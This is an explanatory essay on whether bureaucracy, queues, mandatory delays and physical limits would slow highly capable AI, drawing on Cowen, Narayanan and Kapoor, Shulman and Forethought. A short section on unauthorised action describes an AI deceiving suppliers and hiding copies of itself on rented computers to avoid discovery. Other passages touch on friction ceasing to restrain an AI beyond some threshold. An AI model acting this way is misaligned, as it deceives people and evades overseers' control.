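# Whether bureaucracy would slow a highly capable AI

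## What administrative friction is and which kinds of delay it causes

Administrative friction is the time, money and effort that forms, approvals, reviews and intermediaries add to an action. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much it would slow a highly capable AI, meaning a system that matches or exceeds the best people at most intellectual work. Some also ask how much it would slow superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any person.

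Even if an AI could design every detail of a factory in an hour, the factory could not open until the local authority granted a building permit, a bank agreed to lend, an insurer accepted the risk and a utility agreed to supply power. Each of these is an approval step, a point where an action must wait until a named person or body says yes.

A single step can involve a lot of work. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026), by a task force of the Energy Systems Integration Group that advises the power industry, describes the technical studies, legal agreements and procedural steps needed to connect any very large electricity user, such as a manufacturing plant, to the US grid. Because a big enough plant can disturb supply for everyone else, engineers have to model how it would affect the grid in steady operation, during disturbances and in a short circuit. Some plants also need a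 finer simulation of very fast electrical events. Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist report in *Large Load Reform* that developers in some US regions wait as long as seven years to bring data centres and other facilities online. An AI that designed a factory in an hour instead of the year people would need would not shorten that wait.

### Four kinds of delay

A seven-year wait can consist of very different kinds of delay, and faster thinking shortens some of them much more than others. The effect also depends on who is thinking faster.

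Processing time is the time someone spends preparing, reading or deciding a case. Part of it belongs to the applicant, and an AI working for the factory's owner could cut that part to almost nothing. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, imagines a system that works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The rest of the processing time belongs to the office. A clear, complete file saves the examiner some trouble, but an examiner who reads twenty pages an hour will read an AI's application at the same speed. To shorten that part, the office itself needs a capable AI and permission to rely on it.

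Queue time is the time a case waits because others are ahead of it, and an applicant's cleverness does very little to shorten it. In the simplest textbook model, applications arrive at random at an average rate of λ a month, and one office can decide an average of μ a month, with decision times that also vary at random. The average case then spends 1/(μ − λ) months at the office. With ten decisions and nine arrivals a month, that is one month, of which about three days is work on the case. If arrivals rise to 9.9 a month, perhaps because AI has made applications easy to write, the average rises to ten months, although each case takes the same amount of work as before. If instead the office gets the better tools and can decide twenty a month while nine arrive, the average falls below three days. Real offices are messier, but those near their limit behave roughly this way, and small changes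 in their speed or in the number of filings change the wait a great deal.

Power plants seeking a grid connection can face severe queues. Quartz (2026), citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that US queues held more than 2,060 gigawatts of generation and storage capacity at the end of 2025, about double the capacity of the country's existing power plants. Most of it will never be built. Of the capacity that requested a connection between 2000 and 2019, developers had withdrawn 77% by the end of 2024, and only 13% was running. Speculative requests are also a problem in the queues for large electricity users. ESIG recommends requiring applicants to show proof of land and money, and studying requests in groups once there are too many, because delays compound when engineers take them one at a time. Both remedies are possible without AI, but they require rule changes, which are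 also slow. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six grid operators to justify their rules for large users within 60 days, and Majkut and colleagues expect years of piecemeal reform to follow.

An applicant's AI could still help by picking a site where the grid has spare capacity, or by planning an on-site generator so that the factory needs less power from the grid.

Mandatory delay is a waiting period set by a rule. If the law gives neighbours thirty days to object to the factory, the period lasts thirty days, however quickly the owner wrote the application or the office could decide it. Intelligence can't shorten the period directly, because only the people who made the rule can change it. They probably had a reason for the length, since neighbours need time to hear of the plan, read it and perhaps find a lawyer. If every neighbour had a capable AI to read the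 plan, a legislature might decide that ten days was enough, but it would still have to amend the law. The alternative is to move to another jurisdiction, and Amodei mentions that AI might help to create new ones where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy.

Physical time is the time it takes to build, ship, grow, test or observe something, regardless of paperwork, such as the time concrete takes to harden. Amodei cites experiments on cells and animals, which take days or months with no obvious way to speed them up, and argues that a large project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can remove. Intelligence can find a method that needs less of the slow step, such as a test on cells that replaces one on live animals. That depends on how capable the designers, builders and experimenters are, and a more capable permit office would not shorten physical time.

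Physical delays aren't administrative friction, though complaints about slow projects often conflate the two. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists shortages of skilled labour and equipment, along with local opposition, as threats even to projects that big technology companies back. Local opposition works through the permission process, but a shortage of electricians would remain even if the country abolished every permit. The seven-year waits are probably also a mixture of the two, because large new users often need new lines and substations, which take time to build after everyone has signed.

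Some delays belong to two kinds at once. A clinical trial takes place because a regulator requires it, but the patients' bodies determine how long the researchers must watch them. Amodei thinks bureaucracy adds unnecessary time on top of that. How much it adds has to be measured and will differ from field to field.

### Why institutions have forms and layers

Whether a more intelligent system could avoid a given delay depends partly on why the delay exists. One reason is that people have limited attention.

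Herbert Simon came to this answer through a puzzle about playgrounds in 1930s Milwaukee, which he recalled in his economics Nobel lecture (Simon, 1978). Two agencies ran the city's recreation programme together. Their heads seemed to agree on its aims, yet they quarrelled constantly over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on play supervisors. According to textbook economics, they should have compared the return on the last dollar spent each way. But nobody could measure those returns, so each head judged by the goals of his own department. Simon thought this was the normal condition of human decisions, and he described organisations as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". People manage problems too large for them by settling for good-enough choices, replacing vague goals with ones they can observe, and dividing decisions among specialists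 connected by lines of communication and authority.

A mind without those limits might need little of this administrative machinery, but much of the friction could remain if people still had to read what it produced. In a 1971 essay that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. A new computer or department therefore relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An AI can meet this condition by summarising four hundred pages for an official, but not by sending the official four hundred pages of its own, however good they are.

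Max Weber, the German sociologist whose account of bureaucracy is still the usual starting point, emphasized rules and records. *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (Hurst, 2019) reprints his list of bureaucracy's features, including fixed areas of responsibility, a hierarchy in which higher offices supervise lower ones, written files, trained staff and general rules. Weber contrasted this with government by personal favour, in which a ruler settles each matter through privileges and trusted companions. Under general rules, a factory owner gets the same treatment as the mayor's cousin, at least in principle, and an owner who loses can appeal to a higher office, which can review the file. Greater intelligence can't replace these rules and records, because even a superb official who decided every case on its merits without them would leave the losing side with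 very little to appeal against.

In a passage that *The Anthropology of the State* reprints, Weber listed speed and reduced friction among bureaucracy's advantages, and compared it with other forms of administration as one might compare a machine with handwork. Those other forms were unpaid local notables, who did public business in their spare time, and committees, which had to bargain. He also granted that bureaucracy gets in the way of handling a case as its particulars deserve. His praise is limited evidence about a real planning office because, as *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) explains, he was describing an "ideal type", a deliberately purified model. But his account bears directly on the factory, since he thought it made no difference whether the authority was public or private, and he took the large capitalist firm as a model of strict bureaucracy. Banks and insurers have forms and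 layers for much the same reasons as permit offices.

Forms and layers also exist as checks against error and abuse. In *Red Tape*, as its publisher Brookings describes it, Herbert Kaufman concedes the usual complaints about cost and slowness but credits the same rules with protecting people from tainted food, shoddy products and unfair labour practices. Such checks tend to accumulate. Moynihan explains in *What David Brooks Gets Wrong about the Time Tax* that the mistakes of public bodies make news, so elected officials add offices, reports and rules to prevent the next one, and leave the old ones in place. Each addition can become an administrative layer, a level of staff or organisation that orders, information or money must pass through before reaching the work itself, and where some of them may be lost.

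Administrative friction includes much that is useful, which distinguishes it from red tape in the scholarly sense. Most empirical work defines red tape as rules that remain in force and burden an organisation without serving their purpose, a definition that GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration* (2022) traces to Barry Bozeman in 1993. Some of these rules never had a legitimate purpose, and others no longer serve the one they had. Later researchers objected that this definition requires classifying every procedure as useful or useless, which is hard in practice. Nearly everyone would welcome an AI that removed only the useless steps, but people would first have to agree on which steps those are.

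### Authorised and unauthorised action

All of this assumes that whoever builds the factory seeks permission first. Authorised action, which goes through lawful channels on behalf of an owner or client, faces all four kinds of delay except those it can lawfully avoid, as when a firm generates its own electricity. Amodei, writing about this case, lists "constraints from humans" among the limits on even a very intelligent system. He says that an aligned AI, roughly one with the aims its makers intended, would not want to break laws or harm people to get past them.

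Unauthorised action is action taken without the permission the rules require. An AI acting this way has no reason to wait out a notice period or join a queue, but physical processes would still take just as long. It may also need bank accounts, deliveries, rented machines and electricity. Suppliers of these often ask for documents, so it would have to deceive them or find others who don't ask. Friction then acts less as a delay than as a risk of discovery, and the size of that risk depends on whether anyone actually checks. A factory that draws hundreds of megawatts would be hard to hide from the utility, while a copy of a program on rented computers might be much easier to hide.

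### What friction might slow

"Slow" can refer to one project, the whole economy or an AI's own gain of power, and evidence about one does not fully apply to the others.

Delays add up within a project wherever one step has to wait for the step before it, but separate projects can wait at the same time. If a thousand factories each need three years of approvals, all thousand could be approved after three years, and growth from then on could be fast. If the factories have to wait in the same queue, as they might at a grid operator, some will wait longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, treats diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, as a separate question from how quickly AI itself improves.

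The separation matters most for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability and influence. Sarma and colleagues describe two ways to measure its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, so that a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days and a slow one decades or longer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic output, calling a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. These measures can give different results because AI that improves AI research inside a laboratory needs few outside permissions, so its ability could climb quickly while the economy hardly changed.

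Administrative friction might still slow work in the laboratory, because more computing requires more data centres, which wait for the same grid connections as factories. However capable it is, an AI also needs some control over money, machines or people's decisions to affect the world. Slow factories limit its power only to the extent that this power would come from factories.

### Three views

One view is that institutions will determine how fast progress happens. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), expects slower progress than Amodei does because he considers human imperfections and existing legal and institutional constraints more binding. A second view is that capable AI would automate the paperwork or find lawful ways around it, so that constraints that are tight at first loosen over the years, much as Amodei expects.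 A third is that friction restrains an AI only while it needs human permission and cooperation, and no longer does once the AI passes some threshold of ability.

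## The view that institutions will set the pace

Tyler Cowen expects AI to bring change slowly, though he writes in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that he is about as optimistic about the technology as the people he hears from, many of whom work on it. His doubts are about everything the technology has to work with. He argues that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number reaching patients would still depend on how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approved them.

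The example slightly overstates the case. With ten times as many ideas, companies could submit better ones, so each approval might be worth more even if the yearly number stayed the same. The rate may also depend on the years of trials beforehand rather than on the regulator. Still, most of the extra ideas would have to wait for trials or approval.

Cowen blames regulation, but also workers who hate AI, employers who adopt it late and shortages of energy. In a remark to *The Economist*, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, he adds data, "human stupidity" and sluggish institutions to the list, and says that stronger AI makes the weaknesses of everything else matter more. Only some of these obstacles are administrative. If growth is slow because power stations take years to build, Cowen will have been right about the speed, but bureaucracy won't have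 been the main reason.

Tyler Cowen guesses that AI will raise yearly economic growth by half a percentage point. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he gave the same figure at a New York conference in May 2026, telling the audience to expect growth to rise from 2% to 2.5%. He estimated that 40% to 50% of the US economy, including government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits, would be very slow to adjust. AI improved a great deal in the fifteen months between the two forecasts, but by his argument that shouldn't matter much, because slow institutions limit growth more than the quality of the models does.

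The half a percentage point that Cowen expects AI to add to annual growth would leave income about 16% higher after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. His estimate is close to the lowest of three scenarios from Anthropic, which *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) gives as growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. According to the same article, broadband internet added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. That is about twice the annual effect Cowen expects from AI, though he expects AI's effect to last for decades.

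He stays near 2% mainly because US growth has rarely strayed far from that rate and electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a similar point about computers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. This is good evidence that one input can improve almost without limit while the economy carries on much as before, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that might replace the computer's owner as well.

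Economic growth has also sped up greatly at least once before. In an interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Cowen what he would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who cited bottlenecks as a reason to doubt that growth could ever reach 2%. Cowen said he would tell the farmer it was going to take a long time. He thus concedes that bottlenecks can eventually be overcome, and the remaining dispute is over how soon.

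### Baumol's cost disease

Cowen's claim that slow sectors take up more and more of the economy comes from the economists William Baumol and William Bowen, whose standard example is a string quartet. A Schubert quartet takes four musicians as long to play today as it did in his lifetime. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they would leave for other work if they still earned a nineteenth-century wage. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods.

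Suppose one worker can make A goods or provide one service in a day, and both jobs pay the same wage, so a service costs as much as A goods. Suppose people also want goods and services in equal numbers. With a hundred workers and A = 1, fifty work in each sector, and the economy produces fifty of each. If A rises to 10, about nine workers can make 91 goods while the other 91 provide 91 services. This tenfold rise in factory productivity increases total output by 82% and raises services from half of all spending to 91%. Output can never quite double, however productive the factories become.

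The result depends on people's unwillingness to accept more goods in place of services. Economists write the general case as

Y = [s·X^ρ + (1 − s)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, X is the work that AI can multiply, Z is the work it can't, and s is the share of costs that X accounts for at the start. Both X and Z begin at 1. The number ρ describes how well one can stand in for the other. When ρ is positive they substitute well, and output can grow without limit as X grows. When ρ is negative they substitute poorly, and output can never exceed (1 − s)^(1/ρ), even if AI does its share of the work in unlimited quantity and for nothing.

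| Share of work AI does for nothing | Largest possible output if ρ = −1 (start = 1) | Largest possible output if ρ = −4 (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.2 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19%. The formula gives 19% when the substitution parameter, ρ, is −4, meaning that inputs substitute very poorly for one another. At ρ = −1, the same automation would double output. The result therefore depends heavily on ρ, which nobody can observe directly for an economy with highly capable AI.

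A large slow sector also isn't enough to explain Cowen's own forecast. Suppose 45% of the economy kept growing at 2% a year while AI made the other 55% grow at 20%. Total growth would start at about 12%. If ρ were −4, the fast sector's products would become so cheap that after four years they made up only 8% of spending, and growth would fall to about 3.5%. If ρ were −1, growth would still be about 9% at that point. For growth to be 2.5% from the beginning, most of the supposedly fast sector has to be slow as well, so Cowen has to rely on human bottlenecks inside ordinary firms.

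A permit office also differs from a quartet in that the players' time is part of what the audience pays for, whereas few applicants would mind if the office did its work in a minute. Baumol's model takes the slow sector's slowness as given. Cowen expects it to last because government runs or subsidises much of that sector and such bodies adopt new tools late. As evidence, he invites readers to sit through a meeting of a university's faculty senate. He may well be right, but his claim is about incentives and politics, and the mathematics doesn't settle whether it is true.

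### The O-ring model

The other model Cowen uses deals with people who work together on one product. The economist Michael Kremer published it in 1993 and named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 even though its other parts worked.

In the model, output is

Y = B·q₁·q₂·…·qₙ

where B is the value of a finished product with no faults, and each q is the chance that one participant does their step without spoiling it. Take ten people who each succeed nine times in ten. All ten steps go right only 35% of the time. Now let an AI with a success rate of 99.9% take over nine of the steps and leave a person on the tenth. The success rate jumps to 89%. A perfect AI would raise it only to 90%, because the person still fails one time in ten.

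This fits Cowen's remark that, in work alongside people, most of the extra intelligence of later AI models will be wasted. But the first gain, from 35% to 89%, is very large, so under this model good AI brings a big benefit and superb AI adds a little more. Cowen states a stricter version, in which the worst performer alone sets the level, so improving nine of the ten steps would achieve nothing.

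The formula also deals with mistakes, while bureaucracy mostly causes delay. An office that takes a year to reach each decision but always gets it right has a perfect q. Delay needs a different calculation, so the O-ring model supports the claim about institutions only by analogy.

The model also shows why a firm might replace the person. When nine people work at 90%, replacing the tenth with a 99.9% machine raises the success rate by about four percentage points. If such machines already do the other nine steps, the same replacement adds nearly ten. In this model, the better the AI gets, the more a firm gains by removing the last human and ending the situation that Cowen describes. He allows an exception for specialised calculations in which the machine doesn't need to work with people. The most important question about his essay is how far that exception could spread.

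### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar forecast by tracing how a technology moves from the laboratory into use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI as a powerful tool rather than a new species, not that AI is minor.

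Proponents of this view distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use a product. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds the last stage, diffusion, in which procedures, organisations, laws and norms change to support that use.

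In a hospital, for example, the invention might be a model that can read X-rays, which a company then builds into software that works with the hospital's records. The radiologists would then have to learn when to trust it. Finally, the hospital would have to decide who signs the report, the insurer what to pay for, and a court or legislature who is liable for a missed tumour. A better model might greatly shorten the first two stages, but it would help less with the last, because several bodies have to change their rules and each may wait for the others.

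Narayanan and Kapoor use air traffic control to show how long institutions can take to adopt new technology. It still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They gave this example in September 2025, in a reply to critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They also told readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them that they had misunderstood the view. The forecast assumes that capabilities will keep improving quickly, so the strength of a new model neither confirms nor refutes it.

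Narayanan and Kapoor also said that "deployment is not diffusion". Hundreds of millions of people may be able to open a chatbot without changing how they work. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. The obstacle had largely been that users had to pick the model from a menu, which the developer could change without anyone's permission, so the low figure is weaker evidence of institutional resistance than it looks. They also cite a survey in which 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. This is closer to institutional resistance, because a doctor is responsible for the diagnosis, but the survey describes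 the use of much weaker systems than today's.

In a later note, Narayanan says that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies. These companies still need people, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. Software requires fewer permits than most industries, so this suggests that much of the delay comes from deciding what to build and checking it, and would remain even without government paperwork.

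The strongest criticism they answered concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, was surprised that they hardly discussed it. They replied that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the systems, so better designs can't remove them. In a footnote, they granted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did achieve self-improvement.

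By 2026 that reservation was no longer confined to footnotes. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement arrives. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect the pace to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly capabilities improve. They announced a research organisation to study such bottlenecks. They want serious reform of institutions but also value them as a source of stability.

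### Getting permission to use a company's data

Much of this friction arises inside private firms. *The great data integration schlep*, an essay by a former employee of the software company Palantir, describes what happens after a large manufacturer buys a tool to analyse its data. The data may be on paper, in unsearchable scanned forms, or inside machines on the factory floor. Someone has to find it, get permission to use it and put it into a consistent form before any analysis can start.

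Getting permission is often the hardest part. According to the essay, a vendor may find it easier to make a multimillion-dollar sale than to get the access it needs to deliver what it sold. Departments' security policies contradict each other. Some employees fear that the tool will replace them or make them look bad, and others are busy. One company required prospective vendors to spend more than a million dollars on a secure room before it had agreed to buy anything. The essay gives no typical time for getting permission, but it says that setting up large business software often takes a year or more.

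Even good data may have no effect. At one customer, about ten data scientists worked to produce a single risk score for another department. The head of that department distrusted statistics and discarded the score, and would have done the same with a more accurate one.

Part of the account is out of date. Its author worked at Palantir in 2016 and 2017, and later found chatbots slower at tidying data than ordinary scripts. AI that writes nearly all of a company's code can write those scripts too. But some questions about data can't be answered from the data alone. Two identical columns may be copies from one sensor, or they may come from two sensors that happened to agree that day. To find out, somebody has to ask an engineer or go and look, and programming skill doesn't give the vendor's AI the right to enter the plant.

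Readers of the essay disagreed about how much bureaucracy would slow a capable AI. One argued that an AI could have at least as much access as a human employee, so a firm that could benefit from many more excellent employees could benefit from AI. Another pointed out that banks and similar firms grant access project by project and keep a chain of signatures so that they can hold someone accountable. A manager would have to sign for an AI's access, and might reasonably hesitate if the AI could do more damage than an employee.

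Other work inside firms has similar waits. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas points out that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it. All of these waits exist because a person has to do the next step.

### If AI runs the whole chain

Cowen's two models put low ceilings on output because they leave some of the work to people. In the table above, with ρ at −4, AI that does 99% of the work at no cost can't raise output much more than threefold, and the limit disappears only at 100%. An economy could therefore go through decades of impressive automation with modest growth, then speed up sharply when automation is nearly complete.

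Economists who accept this logic differ mainly over timing. In the Chinese translation of his essay, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Jones writes that growth could pass 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. (He joined Anthropic, on leave from Stanford, after finishing the essay.) In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) cites an earlier paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

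Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, show that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour, because labour then stops being a bottleneck. They don't expect this soon, since it would require fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on the things that AI makes cheap, and several other conditions. They think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They also believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, so their doubts, like Cowen's, are about the rest of the economy. But their baseline implies two to three extra percentage points of growth a year, four to six times Cowen's guess of half a point. That difference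 is a reason not to treat his guess as the consensus among economists.

A single chain of work can run without people long before the whole economy does. A new company could give AI its design, purchasing, accounts and customer service from the first day, without having to persuade existing departments or decipher scanned forms. Narayanan doubts that even this would remove people altogether. He expects AI to take any job that someone can specify as a task, and people to keep the essential work in between that is hard to specify. He also thinks people should keep this work, because these human bottlenecks let them oversee the process, and that they could lose control if AI self-improvement became a fully closed loop. His view is therefore partly a recommendation, which a company could ignore to move faster.

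A highly capable AI can't lawfully ignore a rule that requires a human decision. A factory owner who used AI for everything would still have to wait for the building permit and the notice period. The view that institutions set the pace is strongest for steps like these, which exist because the law requires them, not because people do them better. It is weaker for a firm's internal reviews and meetings, which the owner can abolish, and for new firms that never had them.

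Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this view doesn't apply to misuse. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he agreed with them that AI would affect jobs slowly but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They answered that they had never relied on slow adoption to prevent such harm, since an attacker doesn't need an organisation's approval. They said protection depends instead on building up society's defences and on whether a given capability helps defenders more than attackers.

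## The view that capable AI would automate the paperwork or avoid it

Researchers who expect AI to transform the economy quickly mostly agree with Cowen and Narayanan that institutions are slow, but doubt that they would stay slow once AI could do nearly everything people do. They make four claims, any of which could be true without the others. An AI could file better applications, and more of them. The offices that read the applications could use AI too. New companies run largely by AI wouldn't have to wait for old ones to reorganise. And the gains would be so large that owners and governments would change any rules in the way.

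The claim about applications is the only one that requires nothing beyond a better applicant. An AI-run company needs a willing owner, customers, suppliers and any licences its trade requires. The claims about offices and rules depend on officials, legislators and voters behaving differently than they do now, and most of the dispute is about whether they would.

### Better applications, and more of them

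Carl Shulman, an independent researcher whose ideas about the future have influenced many people in AI, expects AI to provide "unlimited cheap lawyers" to help with paperwork. In a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he reasons that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent an hour in electricity, and supposes that AI will eventually do the work of top professionals on a similar amount of power. A factory owner could then have every page of an application drafted and checked many times for almost nothing.

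The owner could also submit applications at the same time, wherever the rules allow it. If the building permit takes four months, the environmental permit six and the power contract three, applying for all three at once takes six months instead of thirteen. The owner could also apply at ten sites and build at the first to approve, though few owners today would pay for ten full applications to build one factory. If each site had a 30% chance of approval within a year, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one approval would be 97%.

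Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, made a similar point about experiments in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a published debate with the economist Matt Clancy. He said a company could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at roughly the same time, instead of launching one, watching it blow up and trying another the next year. He granted that this might be wasteful and wouldn't allow continuous refinement. Filing ten applications at once has the same drawback, because the applicant can't learn from the first refusal before filing the rest.

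All this works best for an owner whose competitors aren't doing it. If every developer filed at ten sites, offices would receive ten times as many applications, most of which the applicants would expect to abandon. Grid operators already have this problem, though AI has contributed little to it so far. Opponents would also get cheap legal help. A neighbour who can't afford to contest a long environmental study today could have an AI look for every weak assumption in it. Clancy thought that more intelligence might only produce an arms race in politics and in corporate fights over patents.

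Mandatory delays leave an applicant even less room, because planning around them often requires the agency to plan ahead too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the vaccine almost a month after the announcement of the final trial results. One possible cause was a rule that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The rule could explain only about half of the gap, but no applicant could have shortened those 15 days. The agency might have shortened the wait by announcing a provisional date while the trial was still running.

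### Offices that use AI themselves

Shulman also expects AI to work as bureaucrats and advise politicians and voters. AI bureaucrats would help the factory far more than a better application would, because a faster office also shortens the queue.

But an office may need permission to use the AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "unblocking bureaucracy" around government use of advanced AI among the things people should do now, before the fastest progress begins. Forethought's researchers expect AI to become extremely capable, but they evidently don't trust this unblocking to happen by itself.

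Some laws also require a person to decide. Shulman answers that the person will rubber-stamp what AI advisers propose, much as chief executives and politicians already sign work their subordinates wrote. This is realistic for routine cases. An official who spent two minutes on a file instead of two working days could get through several hundred times as many. But an official who might lose her job over a bad permit would have more reason to read the file, and a court might not accept a signature from someone who hadn't read it. So the claim depends on officials trusting the AI enough to sign, and on everyone else accepting this practice. A long record of good recommendations would help with both, but would take time to build. Whether agencies that automate get faster is an empirical question.

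Forethought's researchers think it more likely than not that AI will drive a century of technological progress in a decade, but they expect human brains and institutional schedules to hold back important decisions even when superintelligent advisers are available. They compare this to living through the changes of the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, a two-year wait for a factory permit would span twenty years' worth of technological change, and the factory might be obsolete before anyone approved it.

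Their forecast could hold even if permits are slow, because it is mainly about research. They argue that fields such as mathematics and computer science can advance quickly while drug development lags, and that the average across fields can still be a century of progress in a decade. Cowen's forecast is about economic output, so the two forecasts could both be right for a while.

### Companies that start with AI

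Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that capable AI would solve the problems that keep people from using it. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he starts with AI research, because researchers can do it entirely on computers. He estimates that developers will soon have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million AI researchers, which could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. If the first such systems still couldn't do some kinds of office work, the automated researchers would find out why and fix it. They would then turn to robots. Aschenbrenner thinks software is the main obstacle there, and that robotics would cause a delay of a few years at most.

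This is a good reply to some of the obstacles that sceptics list. If a company makes little use of AI because the AI handles untidy data badly or loses track of long projects, a better AI removes the obstacle, and the company can treat it much like a new employee. But this doesn't answer the factory manager who won't let an outside vendor's AI see the data. Aschenbrenner concedes that "arcane regulation" might keep lawyers and doctors human, and that people might resist the spread of robot factories. He expects an industrial explosion "in whatever domains we remove human-created barriers", and suggests that competition might force countries to remove them for military production. Cowen could accept that an explosion would follow wherever people removed the barriers, but he forecasts that they won't remove most of them.

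A new company has fewer barriers to remove. Shulman points out that management is among the best-paid work, so owners would want AI to do it as soon as it could. Companies that kept slower human managers would lose money to those that didn't. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that the change might be sudden. Managers currently slow the use of AI because they have to work out where it fits, but once AI is the better manager, a company can have the AI work that out instead.

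A new company would still have to enter the market, which is easy enough in software but much harder in the sectors that Cowen expects to be slow. An AI-run hospital would start with more paperwork than an established one, because it would have to apply for all the licences its rival already has. Clancy's examples from the United States include car manufacturers, which usually have to sell through dealers, and professions such as law, plumbing and cosmetology, which require a licence. An AI-run firm could hire a licensed person to sign its work, but that person would be risking their licence and might insist on reading the work first.

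Making physical things requires still more cooperation. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a first stage in which AI directs human workers, before robots can replace them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them work and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the average worker's output, that better planning could triple the average firm's output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double the total again, for a combined increase of roughly tenfold.

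Those figures describe what would be possible if everyone cooperated. Workers would have to accept constant monitoring, and millions of office workers would have to take up manual labour. Davidson and Hadshar write that the actual speed will depend on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors". They tentatively expect that once robots could build more robots, the robot population would initially double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. Workers' cooperation would matter less by then, but the factories would still need sites.

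Many AI researchers have expected the economy to lag far behind what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is weak evidence for slow adoption, because the forecast for full automation had moved by 48 years in a single year, from 2164 to 2116.

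### Gains large enough to change the rules

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) is the most systematic defence of the claim that the rules would give way. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year and go through the main objections to expecting it, beginning with regulation. They judge it "unlikely" that regulation of AI would block such growth.

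Erdil and Besiroglu's main reason is the potential economic gain. AI that could replace most human labour might multiply output many times over, which would give companies and governments a strong motive to get restrictions repealed or find ways round them. Governments would also worry about rivals' military strength. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect controls on AI to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control hasn't stopped more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They add that restrictions on training AI would become harder to enforce over time. Two estimates for image recognition suggest that better software halves the computation needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. If this continued long enough, enforcing a ban might require monitoring nearly everyone who owned a computer.

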